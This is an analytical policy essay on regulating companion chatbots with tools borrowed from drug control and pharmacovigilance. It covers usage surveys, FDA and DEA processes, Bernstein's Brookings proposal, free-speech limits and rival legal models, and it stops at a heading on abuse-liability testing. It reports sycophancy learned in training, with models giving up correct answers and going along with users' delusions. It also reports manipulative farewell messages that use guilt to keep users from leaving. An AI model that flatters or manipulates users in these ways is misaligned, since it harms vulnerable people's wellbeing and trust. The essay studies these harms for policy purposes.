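# What drug scheduling and pharmacovigilance can teach regulators of chatbots that affect the mind

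## Chatbots that affect the mind, and the stages of drug control

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most people encounter chatbots as general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies sell for many uses, including companionship. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many sessions. Two well-known examples, from a presentation by Robb of the family media group Common Sense Media, are Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, and Replika, which its maker markets as a personal friend or partner. The boundary between the two kinds is blurry, and legal definitions vary, with some covering general-purpose assistants. People also use chatbots for purposes their makers didn't intend. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* describes a survey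 of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, in which 69% of those who used generative AI for their mental health used tools not designed for that purpose.

Some chatbots comfort people, flatter them or make them feel attached so strongly that doctors, lawmakers and researchers compare the chatbots to drugs. If the comparison holds, governments already have many tools for regulating these chatbots, developed over a century of dealing with substances that change how people feel.

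### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional purposes depend heavily on what the survey asks. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The figure for emotional support was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

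*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much higher figure of 27% of adult internet users. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. About a third of this group, or roughly 9% of adult internet users, had discussed their feelings with a chatbot, so the two surveys agree more closely than their headline figures do. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people and found that a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily (*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*).

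RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) has the most useful figure on young people, because it comes from a narrow question and can be compared with a similar survey from a year earlier. In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in the earlier survey. Nearly two-thirds of those who had done so had told nobody about it.

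Results from other surveys of young people vary widely around that figure. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of US teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. The highest figure, 72% in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, includes every teenager who had tried an AI companion even once.

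### How a chatbot can act on its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts support. Much of it seems to come from training. Developers commonly refine a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. Raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, so training rewards agreement. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this a proxy failure, because training uses scores as a stand-in for the user's long-term good and can raise the scores without helping the user in the long term.

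*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this tendency on mathematics and medical questions, in which models gave up a correct answer to suit a user's mistaken belief about 15% of the time. In another test, which simulated mental health crises, every model went along with the user's delusions to some degree, and the models offered a safety intervention in only around 40% of the turns that called for one. Both tests date from 2025, so the exact rates apply to older models.

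Memory lets each exchange build on earlier ones. Replika stores past conversations, and any chatbot works from what the user has already typed in the current one. A belief the user voices early therefore shapes later replies, which may strengthen the belief. Dohnány and colleagues tested whether such a loop could start by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user with a set level of paranoia while another played the chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 simulations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. No human took part, so the experiment provides evidence about the model's half of the loop but little about the person's.

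Researchers describe model behaviour as relationship-seeking when it builds a personal bond, for example through simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Au Yeung and colleagues cite an experiment in which details as small as a generated voice and the use of "I" instead of "the system" increased people's trust. It is less clear that a human-like manner makes people easier to persuade. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious.

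Finally, a chatbot is available at any hour and never gets bored. Scientific American lists this constant availability among the features that draw teenagers to chatbots for support. Dohnány and colleagues argue that this ease may be a problem for socially anxious people, because conversations without any risk of rejection can displace the human contact in which people practise getting along with others and find out that they are wrong.

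### Reported harms and benefits

The harms that people report include emotional dependence, worsened delusions and self-harm. Dependence here means impaired control over use, or distress or withdrawal symptoms when use stops. During outages at Character.AI, the AI Security Institute saw spikes in negative posts in a Reddit community for the app's users, some of whom described symptoms of withdrawal. In Common Sense Media's census, 42% of children who use AI daily said a month without it would be hard, though this covers AI of every kind, including homework help. Au Yeung and colleagues describe delusional cases that typically start with innocuous everyday use and develop over many conversations into beliefs that the user has a spiritual mission, that the chatbot is sentient or that it returns the user's love. They also note media reports of suicides after apparent encouragement from a chatbot.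 In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15%, about 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because any population of 800 million will include many people in crisis.

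The surveys have the same uncertainty. Students who turn to AI in emotional distress report worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), but this may be because unhappy students are more likely to seek it out. Gallup's researchers give the same warning about their finding that young people with AI companions are lonelier.

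Users also report benefits, and more often than harms. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 77% of those who use AI socially or emotionally said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to it, while 16% said they feel worse. Dohnány and colleagues mention users who described greater happiness and fewer suicidal thoughts. For people who can't get a therapist, or have no adult to confide in, a chatbot may be the only listener available. How much chatbots help is harder to establish. In RAND's survey, 92% of young users called the advice helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery rather than the quality of the advice. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* found that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time, especially where AI replaced care. In Verasight's *For many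 users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a small US poll, 45% reported no change in their loneliness, 10% said chatbots had eased it, and 5% said chatbots had worsened it.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists often call the delusional cases "AI psychosis". The term is not a diagnosis, and psychiatrists disagree about whether it should become one. Some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" because the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, whereas psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis", which implies a link but not necessarily a cause.

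Much of the case for an official category is practical. Clinicians would know to ask about chatbots, researchers could count cases by common criteria, and regulators could track them. Another argument is based on the symptoms. People have long had delusions about technology, but a machine that helps its user elaborate the delusion, turn by turn, is arguably new.

But Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of news stories, individual case reports and early observational data. Journalists hear about the dramatic cases, and nobody knows how many heavy users come to no harm. Some patients may have been falling ill anyway, with the chatbot supplying the content of the delusion rather than causing it. Existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already fit many of them. The label could also hide other harms, such as mania, or endless reassurance-seeking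 in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The objection about cause seems the hardest to answer for now, and "AI-associated" is about as strong a term as the evidence supports.

### One sedative's path through drug control

Suppose a company has made a new sleeping pill. In the United States, the two main agencies that would regulate it are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which controls drugs that people are liable to abuse.

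The company first tests the pill in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the FDA to try it on people. Human trials usually run in three phases: a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a tolerable dose, then perhaps a few hundred patients with insomnia, then a larger group, often in the thousands, in which some patients take the drug and others take a placebo or an existing treatment. Because the pill acts on the brain, the company must also study its abuse liability (the FDA usually calls this "abuse potential"), which is the likelihood that people will use it for its rewarding psychological effects rather than as treatment. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) estimates that getting a drug to market takes about nine years.

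The FDA then weighs the pill's benefits against its risks for a stated purpose, such as treating insomnia in adults. The purpose a maker claims for a product is called its intended use, and it largely determines whether US law treats the product as a drug or medical device at all. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) approves medicines in the UK. The European Commission approves most new medicines in the EU, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency.

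After approval, this pill still can't be sold in pharmacies until the government schedules it, which means placing it in a legal class that determines how strictly it is controlled. The FDA prepares a scientific analysis, the Department of Health and Human Services sends a recommendation to the DEA, and the DEA makes the rule. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires them to consider eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology, its pattern of abuse, the risk to public health and its potential to cause dependence. Schedule I, the strictest of five, holds drugs such as heroin that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The new pill would probably join diazepam (Valium) and zolpidem (Ambien) in Schedule IV. UK ministers make the equivalent decision after consulting an expert advisory council, while EU countries keep their own national lists.

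The next stage limits how people get the drug. The FDA approves a label that gives the dose, the warnings and the patients who should avoid the drug. Federal rules also limit a prescription for a Schedule IV drug to five refills, all within six months of the date on the prescription. In the UK, a prescription for a comparable sedative lapses after 28 days.

Even a good trial will miss rare harms. If a pill causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a single case. That is why medicines also need pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of their harms, chiefly after they go on sale. It relies on reports of adverse events, which are harmful occurrences during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. The company must report serious, unexpected ones to the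 FDA within 15 days, and doctors and patients can also submit reports. FDA staff search the reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible new harm and need investigation. The MHRA collects reports through its Yellow Card scheme, and the EU through a database called EudraVigilance. The process can be slow. The first benzodiazepine went on sale in 1960, but the FDA did not require makers of these drugs, which include diazepam, to put abuse, dependence and withdrawal in the label's most prominent warning until 2020.

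If a signal turns out to be serious, the FDA can require new warnings, restrict how pharmacies dispense the pill or move to withdraw its approval. A recall may also follow, in which a product already on the market is removed or corrected. Companies carry out most drug recalls voluntarily, often for a single faulty batch, but since 2018 the FDA has been able to order recalls of controlled substances. In the UK the MHRA does this work, and in the EU mainly national regulators do.

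### Medicines, controlled drugs and legal recreational products

The sleeping pill is both a medicine and a controlled drug, but the two categories have different criteria. Regulators approve a medicine for sale when there is evidence that it has a particular benefit. Governments schedule drugs because of the danger that people will abuse them. Most medicines, such as antibiotics, are not on any schedule. Some scheduled drugs have no approved medical use, and supplying them outside licensed research is generally a crime.

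Alcohol and tobacco fit neither description. Congress expressly left both out of the Controlled Substances Act, and their makers don't have to show any medical benefit. Governments accept that adults will use these products for pleasure and try to limit the damage through taxes, warnings, sellers' licences, advertising rules and a minimum age, which is 21 for both in the United States and 18 for alcohol in the UK. Such rules can still be strict. Since 2009 the FDA has reviewed new tobacco products before sale. It considers whether allowing them is appropriate for the protection of public health, because cigarettes could not meet a standard of safety and effectiveness.

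Each category suggests a different model for regulating chatbots. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression is making the kind of claim made for a medicine. General-purpose chatbots make no such claim, so medical device rules don't cover them, as Dohnány and colleagues note. A regulator concerned mainly with dependence would follow the model of controlled drugs and sort chatbots by how strongly people become attached to them. The recreational model would let adults choose for themselves and focus on protecting children. Advocates sometimes mix these models. Brookings' commentary describes a ban on minors' access as the sort of tool that governments use for harmful drugs and medical devices, but a product that adults may buy freely and children may not buy at all is regulated more like beer than like a medicine.

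Six tools from these regimes might be used on chatbots: abuse-liability testing, scheduling, dose limits, adverse event reporting, recall and minimum ages. Dose means how much of a product a person receives. It is measured in milligrams for a pill, and might be measured for a chatbot by time, number of sessions or the intensity of a behaviour. Minimum ages online depend on age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age, including self-declaration, document checks and estimation by software.

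## The argument for regulating chatbots like drugs

The fullest case for borrowing the drug regulator's tools comes from the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution. Bernstein writes about "AI companion bots", a term that covers specialised apps such as Replika and also the companion features of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The brief leaves out chatbots for therapy and for the care of elderly people. Its argument comes down to four premises:

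1. Chatbots seriously harm some of the people who use them.
2. A product's effect on health, rather than its maker's intent, should decide whether health regulation applies to it.
3. Competition for users' time stops companies from fixing the harm on their own.
4. The tools of drug regulation would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

If all four hold, governments should make companies show that a companion chatbot is safe before they launch it. Bernstein would have companies prove that the chatbot stays within its guardrails (the limits that stop it from, say, encouraging self-harm), doesn't foster excessive use, and doesn't displace human relationships. An agency would then monitor the product for as long as people use it and could order a recall. That agency could be the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission (which polices unfair business practices), or a new body.

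### Harm, and why companies may not fix it

Bernstein describes three layers of harm. Missing guardrails let a chatbot encourage suicide or hold sexual conversations with a minor. Some companies also design their chatbots to make users attached, so that they stay online. And people who spend their time with chatbots may lose social skills or never develop them. The evidence on guardrails is the most direct, but whether chatbots caused the deaths and breakdowns in the news is a separate and harder question. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, treat these cases as warnings of how a chatbot could plausibly do serious harm, not as proof that chatbots generally cause such outcomes.

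The claim about social skills is more speculative. Bernstein ties it to the decline in the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spend with friends in person, from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. But according to the US surgeon general, the figure was already down to 40 minutes in 2020, during the pandemic and two years before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can account for very little of the decline. Still, the argument depends only on chatbots seriously harming some users. With hundreds of millions of users, even a rare harm would affect many people.

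Companies profit when users become attached to their chatbots, so competition discourages caution. If a company makes its chatbot less flattering, or has it let users leave without urging them to stay, users will spend less time with it, and some will move to a rival that still flatters them. Each company therefore has a reason to keep the features that hold users, even if all of them would prefer a market without such features. A rule that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, and Bernstein compares it to safety standards for cars.

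Some evidence suggests that chatbots on the market hold people in this way. According to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 chatbot farewell messages and found that more than a third used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. Some played on guilt, and others hinted at a secret. People who received these messages stayed longer.

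But Bernstein goes too far in writing that no company can act safely alone. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from its chatbots. Fraser and colleagues rate OpenAI's own safety measures on unhealthy attachment as world-leading, though light on accountability and transparency. Both companies were facing lawsuits at the time, and Character.AI acted two weeks after California passed a law on companion chatbots. Companies can also reverse voluntary measures. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax restrictions that had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users. The evidence supports the weaker premise that companies make their chatbots safer, often under legal pressure, but competition can lead them to undo those changes.

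### The intended-use rule

The premise that effects should trigger regulation conflicts with how US law defines a medical device. A product counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. In 2016 Congress narrowed this definition to exclude software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to disease.

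The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the agency separates medical devices from wellness products, which it mostly leaves alone. The maker of a wellness product can claim only general benefits, such as relaxation, better sleep or higher self-esteem. The product must also be low risk, which rules out anything that pierces the skin or is implanted, and any technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The agency's first example of software that isn't a device is a program that plays music to "soothe and relax" its user.

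A companion chatbot fits easily on the wellness side if its maker sells it as a friend who helps you unwind, because that claim is about stress. The same software would be a device if the maker advertised it as a treatment for an anxiety disorder. Between the two are products whose makers say that healthy habits may help someone live well with anxiety. These may legally be devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against them, a policy called enforcement discretion. The 2026 guidance does not specifically address AI products, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) points out, and it leaves open how the policy applies to generative AI.

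The intended-use rule lets a company know in advance which regime it falls under, but the company also chooses the words that describe its product's use. At a 2025 FDA hearing, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area in which companies market products one way and people use them as mental health tools. Two academics, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, said at the same hearing that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. The rule wasn't written for products that make medical claims their makers never approved.

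Bernstein proposes moving "from intent to impact", and the brief offers a precedent. Regulators once supervised only software inside machines such as X-ray scanners, but in 2013 they began to treat standalone software as a possible medical device. That change concerned the product's form, however. Intent remained the test, because an international forum of regulators defined the new category as software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. When Congress revisited the subject in 2016, it removed some software from the definition of a medical device.

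Other areas of law offer stronger precedents. When a government schedules a drug, it considers the drug's pharmacology and pattern of abuse, and the maker's purpose doesn't settle the matter. Tobacco regulation is another precedent. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, arguing that their makers intended nicotine's effects on the body. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had given the agency no such authority, and in 2009 Congress passed a separate tobacco law with its own standard. That history suggests that a product's effects can justify regulating it, but that legislators have to authorize the regulation. Bernstein maintains that the approach does not require expanding the FDA's authority, but some agency would still need a new law to give it the powers that the brief describes.

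### The FDA and therapy chatbots

The FDA has concentrated on products with a medical purpose. In November 2025 it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the opening that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none used generative AI to treat or diagnose a mental health condition.

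The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical therapy chatbot that a doctor prescribes for home use to an adult with major depression who refuses to see a therapist. Members thought the chatbot could bring treatment to people in rural or poorly served areas. They worried that it might invent facts, miss signs of trouble that a human therapist would catch, or change in performance over time. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient first, and a label with crisis information and a warning against overuse. They also doubted that trials should compare users with people on a waiting list, who get no treatment and so set a low bar.

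The FDA then posed a harder scenario, in which people could buy the chatbot without a prescription and it diagnosed them itself. Members were more comfortable with this for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. One risk they discussed was that users would start to see the chatbot as human and form an unhealthy attachment to it. For patients under 22, they wanted developers to build separate versions for each age group and test them in large trials.

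Members of the public spoke about products the scenario left out. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young people with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many of these patients already use them for mental health support. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that existing rules are enough for low-risk products. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research said the line between wellness and treatment is flawed because a user with mild worries can quickly reach a crisis.

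Some chatbots do seem able to pass the kind of trial that drugs must pass. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee how his team built Therabot, a therapy chatbot. The team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the models gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The team then had experts write the training conversations, and the resulting chatbot improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. The consumer group Public Citizen wants at least two such trials before the FDA approves any psychotherapy chatbot, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026).

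The main development since the meeting is the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026. The agency is considering a scheme that would grade each device on how independently it acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. The agency would test devices somewhat as medical schools test trainees, with standard examinations followed by checks in clinical settings. It might also accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that it would, because in practice the agency has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices.

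None of this is policy yet, so a company that sells companionship rather than treatment still has no FDA approval to seek. The FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion and leaves aside whether the agency would need new legal powers. The agency received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, used its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to urge the agency not to use the word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition.

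### Novels, sad songs and therapists

Bernstein's premise needs a limiting principle. If effects on health were enough to trigger regulation, a regulator could treat novels, songs and therapy as drugs, which hardly anyone wants. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself, had a reputation for inspiring imitators, and Leipzig banned it. A sad song can make a low mood worse. Therapists change how clients think and feel by talking to them, and some clients grow dependent on their therapist or deteriorate.

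Regulating only products that act chemically would exempt books, but it would exempt chatbots too. A better rule would be based on severity, and the regulator could act only when a product seriously harms some minimum share of its users. Most novels and songs would be exempt under this rule. *Werther* might not be, if the stories of copycat suicides are true, and psychotherapy might not be either.

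A novel such as *Werther* also differs from a chatbot in that it has the same words for every reader and it ends. A companion chatbot responds to what a lonely person types, stores it for later and may plead with the person to stay. This difference separates chatbots from novels and songs, but not from therapists, who also respond to what people tell them. However, therapists already need a licence, owe their clients professional duties and can be sued for malpractice, so the law has dealt in other ways with the danger they pose.

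A workable principle might therefore apply health regulation to commercial products that respond to each user individually, simulate a personal relationship, and cause serious harm or dependence in a measurable share of users. Some video games with romantic characters might also qualify, which seems right if they do comparable harm.

The bills that Bernstein favours only partly achieve the proposed shift from intent to impact. They cover chatbots that simulate companionship but not those that plan holidays or answer questions about a phone plan. One New York bill lists specific features, including emotional appeals and the storage of personal information in memory. The bills define their target by its design rather than by what companies claim about it, and they don't require proof that a particular product harms anyone. This is easier to enforce than a test of each product's actual effects,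 but a harmless companion would face the same restrictions as a dangerous one.

Fraser and colleagues raise a different worry, that health language can make users look ill. In the research they review, people usually know that the chatbot isn't a person, often use it alongside human relationships, and don't fit the stereotype of the social failure. A regulator could address this worry by treating dependence as a property of some products and patterns of use, without presuming that every attached user has a disorder.

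### How software differs from a substance

There is a more practical reason to doubt the premise that drug regulators' tools would work at acceptable cost. Regulators developed those tools for substances, and software behaves differently in several ways.

A pill that the FDA approved ten years ago still contains the same molecule, but a chatbot may change every few weeks, so a safety trial of one version is weak evidence about the next. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of change that concern the FDA: the seller may update or retrain the software, the model may keep evolving in use, or another company may alter the underlying model. Bernstein emphasizes systems that modify themselves by learning from data. For most chatbots, new releases are probably the larger issue, because a model's parameters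 usually stay fixed between them.

Zuckerman told the FDA's committee that a constantly changing system is nearly impossible to evaluate, particularly for an understaffed agency. The FDA partly addresses this with predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future updates in advance and the agency approves them as a package. At the same meeting, Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT proposed that makers give outside researchers direct access to the model to run simulated crises on it repeatedly. This would catch many dangerous changes, but only those that show up in the crises someone thought to simulate.

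Chatbots also behave differently with different users. Every ten-milligram tablet from a good factory is the same, even if people's bodies handle it differently. A generative AI device can produce different outputs from similar inputs (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the conversation depends on what the user says. A trial might find that a chatbot helps people on average and still miss the rare conversation that goes badly wrong over three weeks. This variation makes trials before launch less informative and monitoring after launch more important.

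A sleeping pill has only a few uses, but the same chatbot may help a teenager with algebra and later discuss suicide with them. The parents of Adam Raine, a high school student who died by suicide, describe such a progression in their lawsuit against OpenAI. Withdrawing the chatbot would also end the help with algebra. A regulator could restrict only the intimate conversations, but the software would have to detect them, which is hard because users don't announce when a conversation about homework has turned into something else.

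The hardest case for a regulator is a model with downloadable weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, change it and run it in private. Drug control depends on inspectors checking what passes through factories, wholesalers and pharmacies, but a copied model needs none of these. Bernstein suggests making Apple and Google remove unlawful companions from their app stores, and putting pressure on payment companies, as the US did with online gambling. These measures would reach most commercial apps, including foreign ones, but not a model stored on someone's laptop. Governments still license bars even though people can brew at home, and most people will probably keep using the more convenient commercial apps. However, the people most attached to a companion have the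 strongest reason to run one themselves.

Other differences help the regulator. Drug companies don't see what happens after a patient swallows a pill, and have to rely on someone to report it. Chatbot companies commonly keep records of the conversations. In response to the complaint that monitoring would be a burden, Bernstein argues that companies already collect the data for advertising and training models, so regulators only need to make them share it. Regulators would have to protect users' privacy, since the records contain some of the most personal things people write. A company can also randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot and compare the results, while a drug maker would need months or years to recruit people for a similar test.

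Chatbots are also quicker to repair. Carmakers now fix some defects with an "over-the-air" recall, a software update that doesn't require a visit to a garage. Similarly, a chatbot company could disable a harmful feature for every user of its hosted service within a day. But a bad update can reach everyone just as fast, so the advantage depends on close monitoring. Together, the differences favour the drug controls that apply after a product goes on sale over the long trials beforehand.

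### Free speech

Unlike pills, chatbots produce mainly words, and in the US the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. The best-known ruling on chatbots comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following a long romantic exchange with one of its chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that users have a right to receive the chatbot's words.

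In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech. She also let Garcia pursue product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

In *Garcia*, a trial judge postponed deciding whether a companion chatbot's output is protected speech. The companies and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Bernstein cites only this case for the claim that courts have so far declined to treat such output as protected speech, which reads too much into the decision.

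A later social media case also gives the regulator some help. A young woman, K.G.M., sued several platforms in a California state court for addicting her as a child. In November 2025 the judge let the case go to trial, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Bernstein takes the verdict as confirmation that courts will treat harmful design as a defective product rather than as expression. The verdict lends some support to that view, but it doesn't bind other courts, and a damages award differs from a law that sets in advance what chatbots may output.

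An older precedent, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), points the other way. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had argued that games are more dangerous than books because they are interactive, and the majority answered that good books draw readers in too. A state that singled out chatbots because they respond to users would have to explain why interactivity matters for chatbots when it didn't for games. It could point out that no human writes a chatbot's replies, but the courts have not yet settled what legal difference that makes.

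Bernstein argues that human-like design, sycophancy and features that prolong use are "functional rather than expressive". Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The argument is convincing for break reminders and notification limits, which work the same way whatever the conversation is about. It is much less convincing for flattery and simulated love, which consist of words. A rule against a chatbot calling its user's theory brilliant concerns content, so a court could apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. But flattery and simulated love are central to the harm Bernstein wants to prevent. This objection has less force outside the US, and Australia already enforces a safety code that covers companion chatbots.

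### Lost benefits and over-regulation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes the opposing case in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*. AI companions let people try out sides of their personality that they hide in ordinary life. They can tutor a pupil without judgement, help someone work through a bad day, and answer when no friend is awake. ITIF argues that legislators who look only at the risks will take these benefits away, especially from the young, and that people had similar fears about addiction to television, video games and social media.

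ITIF does accept that poorly designed companions can create unhealthy attachments, particularly in children, and it considers some rules reasonable. These include limits on rewards that tempt people to stay longer, notices telling users that the companion is not human, and a role for licensed professionals in mental health chatbots. It disagrees with Bernstein mainly about bans for minors, broad legal duties, and whether a company should need permission before launch.

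The opponents have the stronger argument on that last point, at least if permission means anything like the present system. Brookings puts the average time to market for medical devices at about seven years, which is less than for drugs but longer than ChatGPT has existed. Any version that finished the process would be obsolete. Bernstein replies that a refusal is rarely final. More than a third of drug applications get a letter asking the company to fix problems and try again, and most of those resubmitted are eventually approved. But this doesn't address what people lose while they wait. In a study that Bernstein cites, 3% of the student participants said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, but a regulator should count the deaths that chatbots may have prevented as well as those they may have caused.

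Past panics are a less persuasive argument against regulation. Television doesn't respond to its viewers, so earlier alarms about it are of little use in judging chatbots, and it is far from clear that the alarm over social media was false. A quick set of standard tests before launch, with close monitoring afterwards, would sacrifice fewer of the benefits of chatbots than a clinical trial for every version, but it would also catch fewer problems.

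### Rival legal models

Some scholars accept that chatbots can do harm but doubt that drug regulation is the right response. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* reports that Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero would have judges apply product liability law. AI companies would owe users a duty of care, and an injured person could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. This needs no new agency and no approval before launch. The threat of damages also gives companies a reason to fix dangers that no regulator has thought of. But a lawsuit comes only after someone has been hurt. Each family has to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when the user was already unwell, and the public may learn little from a settlement.

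Product liability and drug-style regulation can coexist, but regulation may weaken liability. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the FDA's committee that once the agency authorises a self-directed therapy chatbot, its maker may use the authorisation as a defence against lawsuits. A legislature that wanted both would need to state in law that authorisation doesn't block liability claims.

Clare Huntington of Columbia Law School draws on family law and sees companion chatbots as a new kind of relationship. Huntington is less worried that people will mistake a chatbot for a human than that they will become attached to it as they would to a human. Rules that only require companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial are therefore not enough, in Huntington's view. Family law offers principles for relationships with unequal power, and regulators could use them to ask whether users can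 leave, whether the company makes clear that the chatbot's empathy is simulated, and what prevents coercive or abusive intimacy. According to Columbia University, Huntington doesn't propose treating chatbots as spouses, and sees the imbalance of power as being between the user and the company that runs the chatbot.

The family model covers two things that the drug model handles poorly: the relationship itself matters to the user, and ending it can hurt. But the family model is of little use for testing or counting harms, and its usual remedies suit disputes between particular people better than a product with millions of users.

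A duty of loyalty is the most developed of the alternatives, because state legislators have already drafted it. A Virginia bill would bar companies from putting engagement ahead of users' well-being, and a North Carolina bill would forbid them to foster emotional dependence, without listing particular features. Fraser and colleagues argue for a similarly open-ended duty of care. They say rules about listed risks don't limit the power a company gains from managing its users' intimate lives, so a company can follow every rule and still exploit that power. Bernstein also supports a broad duty of loyalty, partly because it could protect adults, whom bans for minors don't cover.

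ITIF objects that nobody knows what such a duty requires. Courts haven't defined it for chatbots, so a cautious company might remove any warmth from its chatbot to avoid being sued. The worry is fair for the first few years. Doctors and trustees also have open-ended duties, but they have generations of court decisions to guide them. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty sooner by publishing examples of conduct that breaches the duty, such as a farewell message that plays on guilt, and by setting tests that a company can pass to show good faith. Drug regulators' experience of measuring harm would be useful for this, even if chatbots were never classified as drugs.

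## Testing chatbots for abuse liability

Before a company sells a drug that acts on the brain, it has to estimate how likely people are to abuse it (its abuse liability, or abuse potential). The FDA's *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017) explains how. A similar test for chatbots would let a regulator judge a product by how strongly it keeps people using it, whatever its maker claims it is for. Researchers have already run one large trial that comes close to such a test.

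### Abuse, dependence and tolerance

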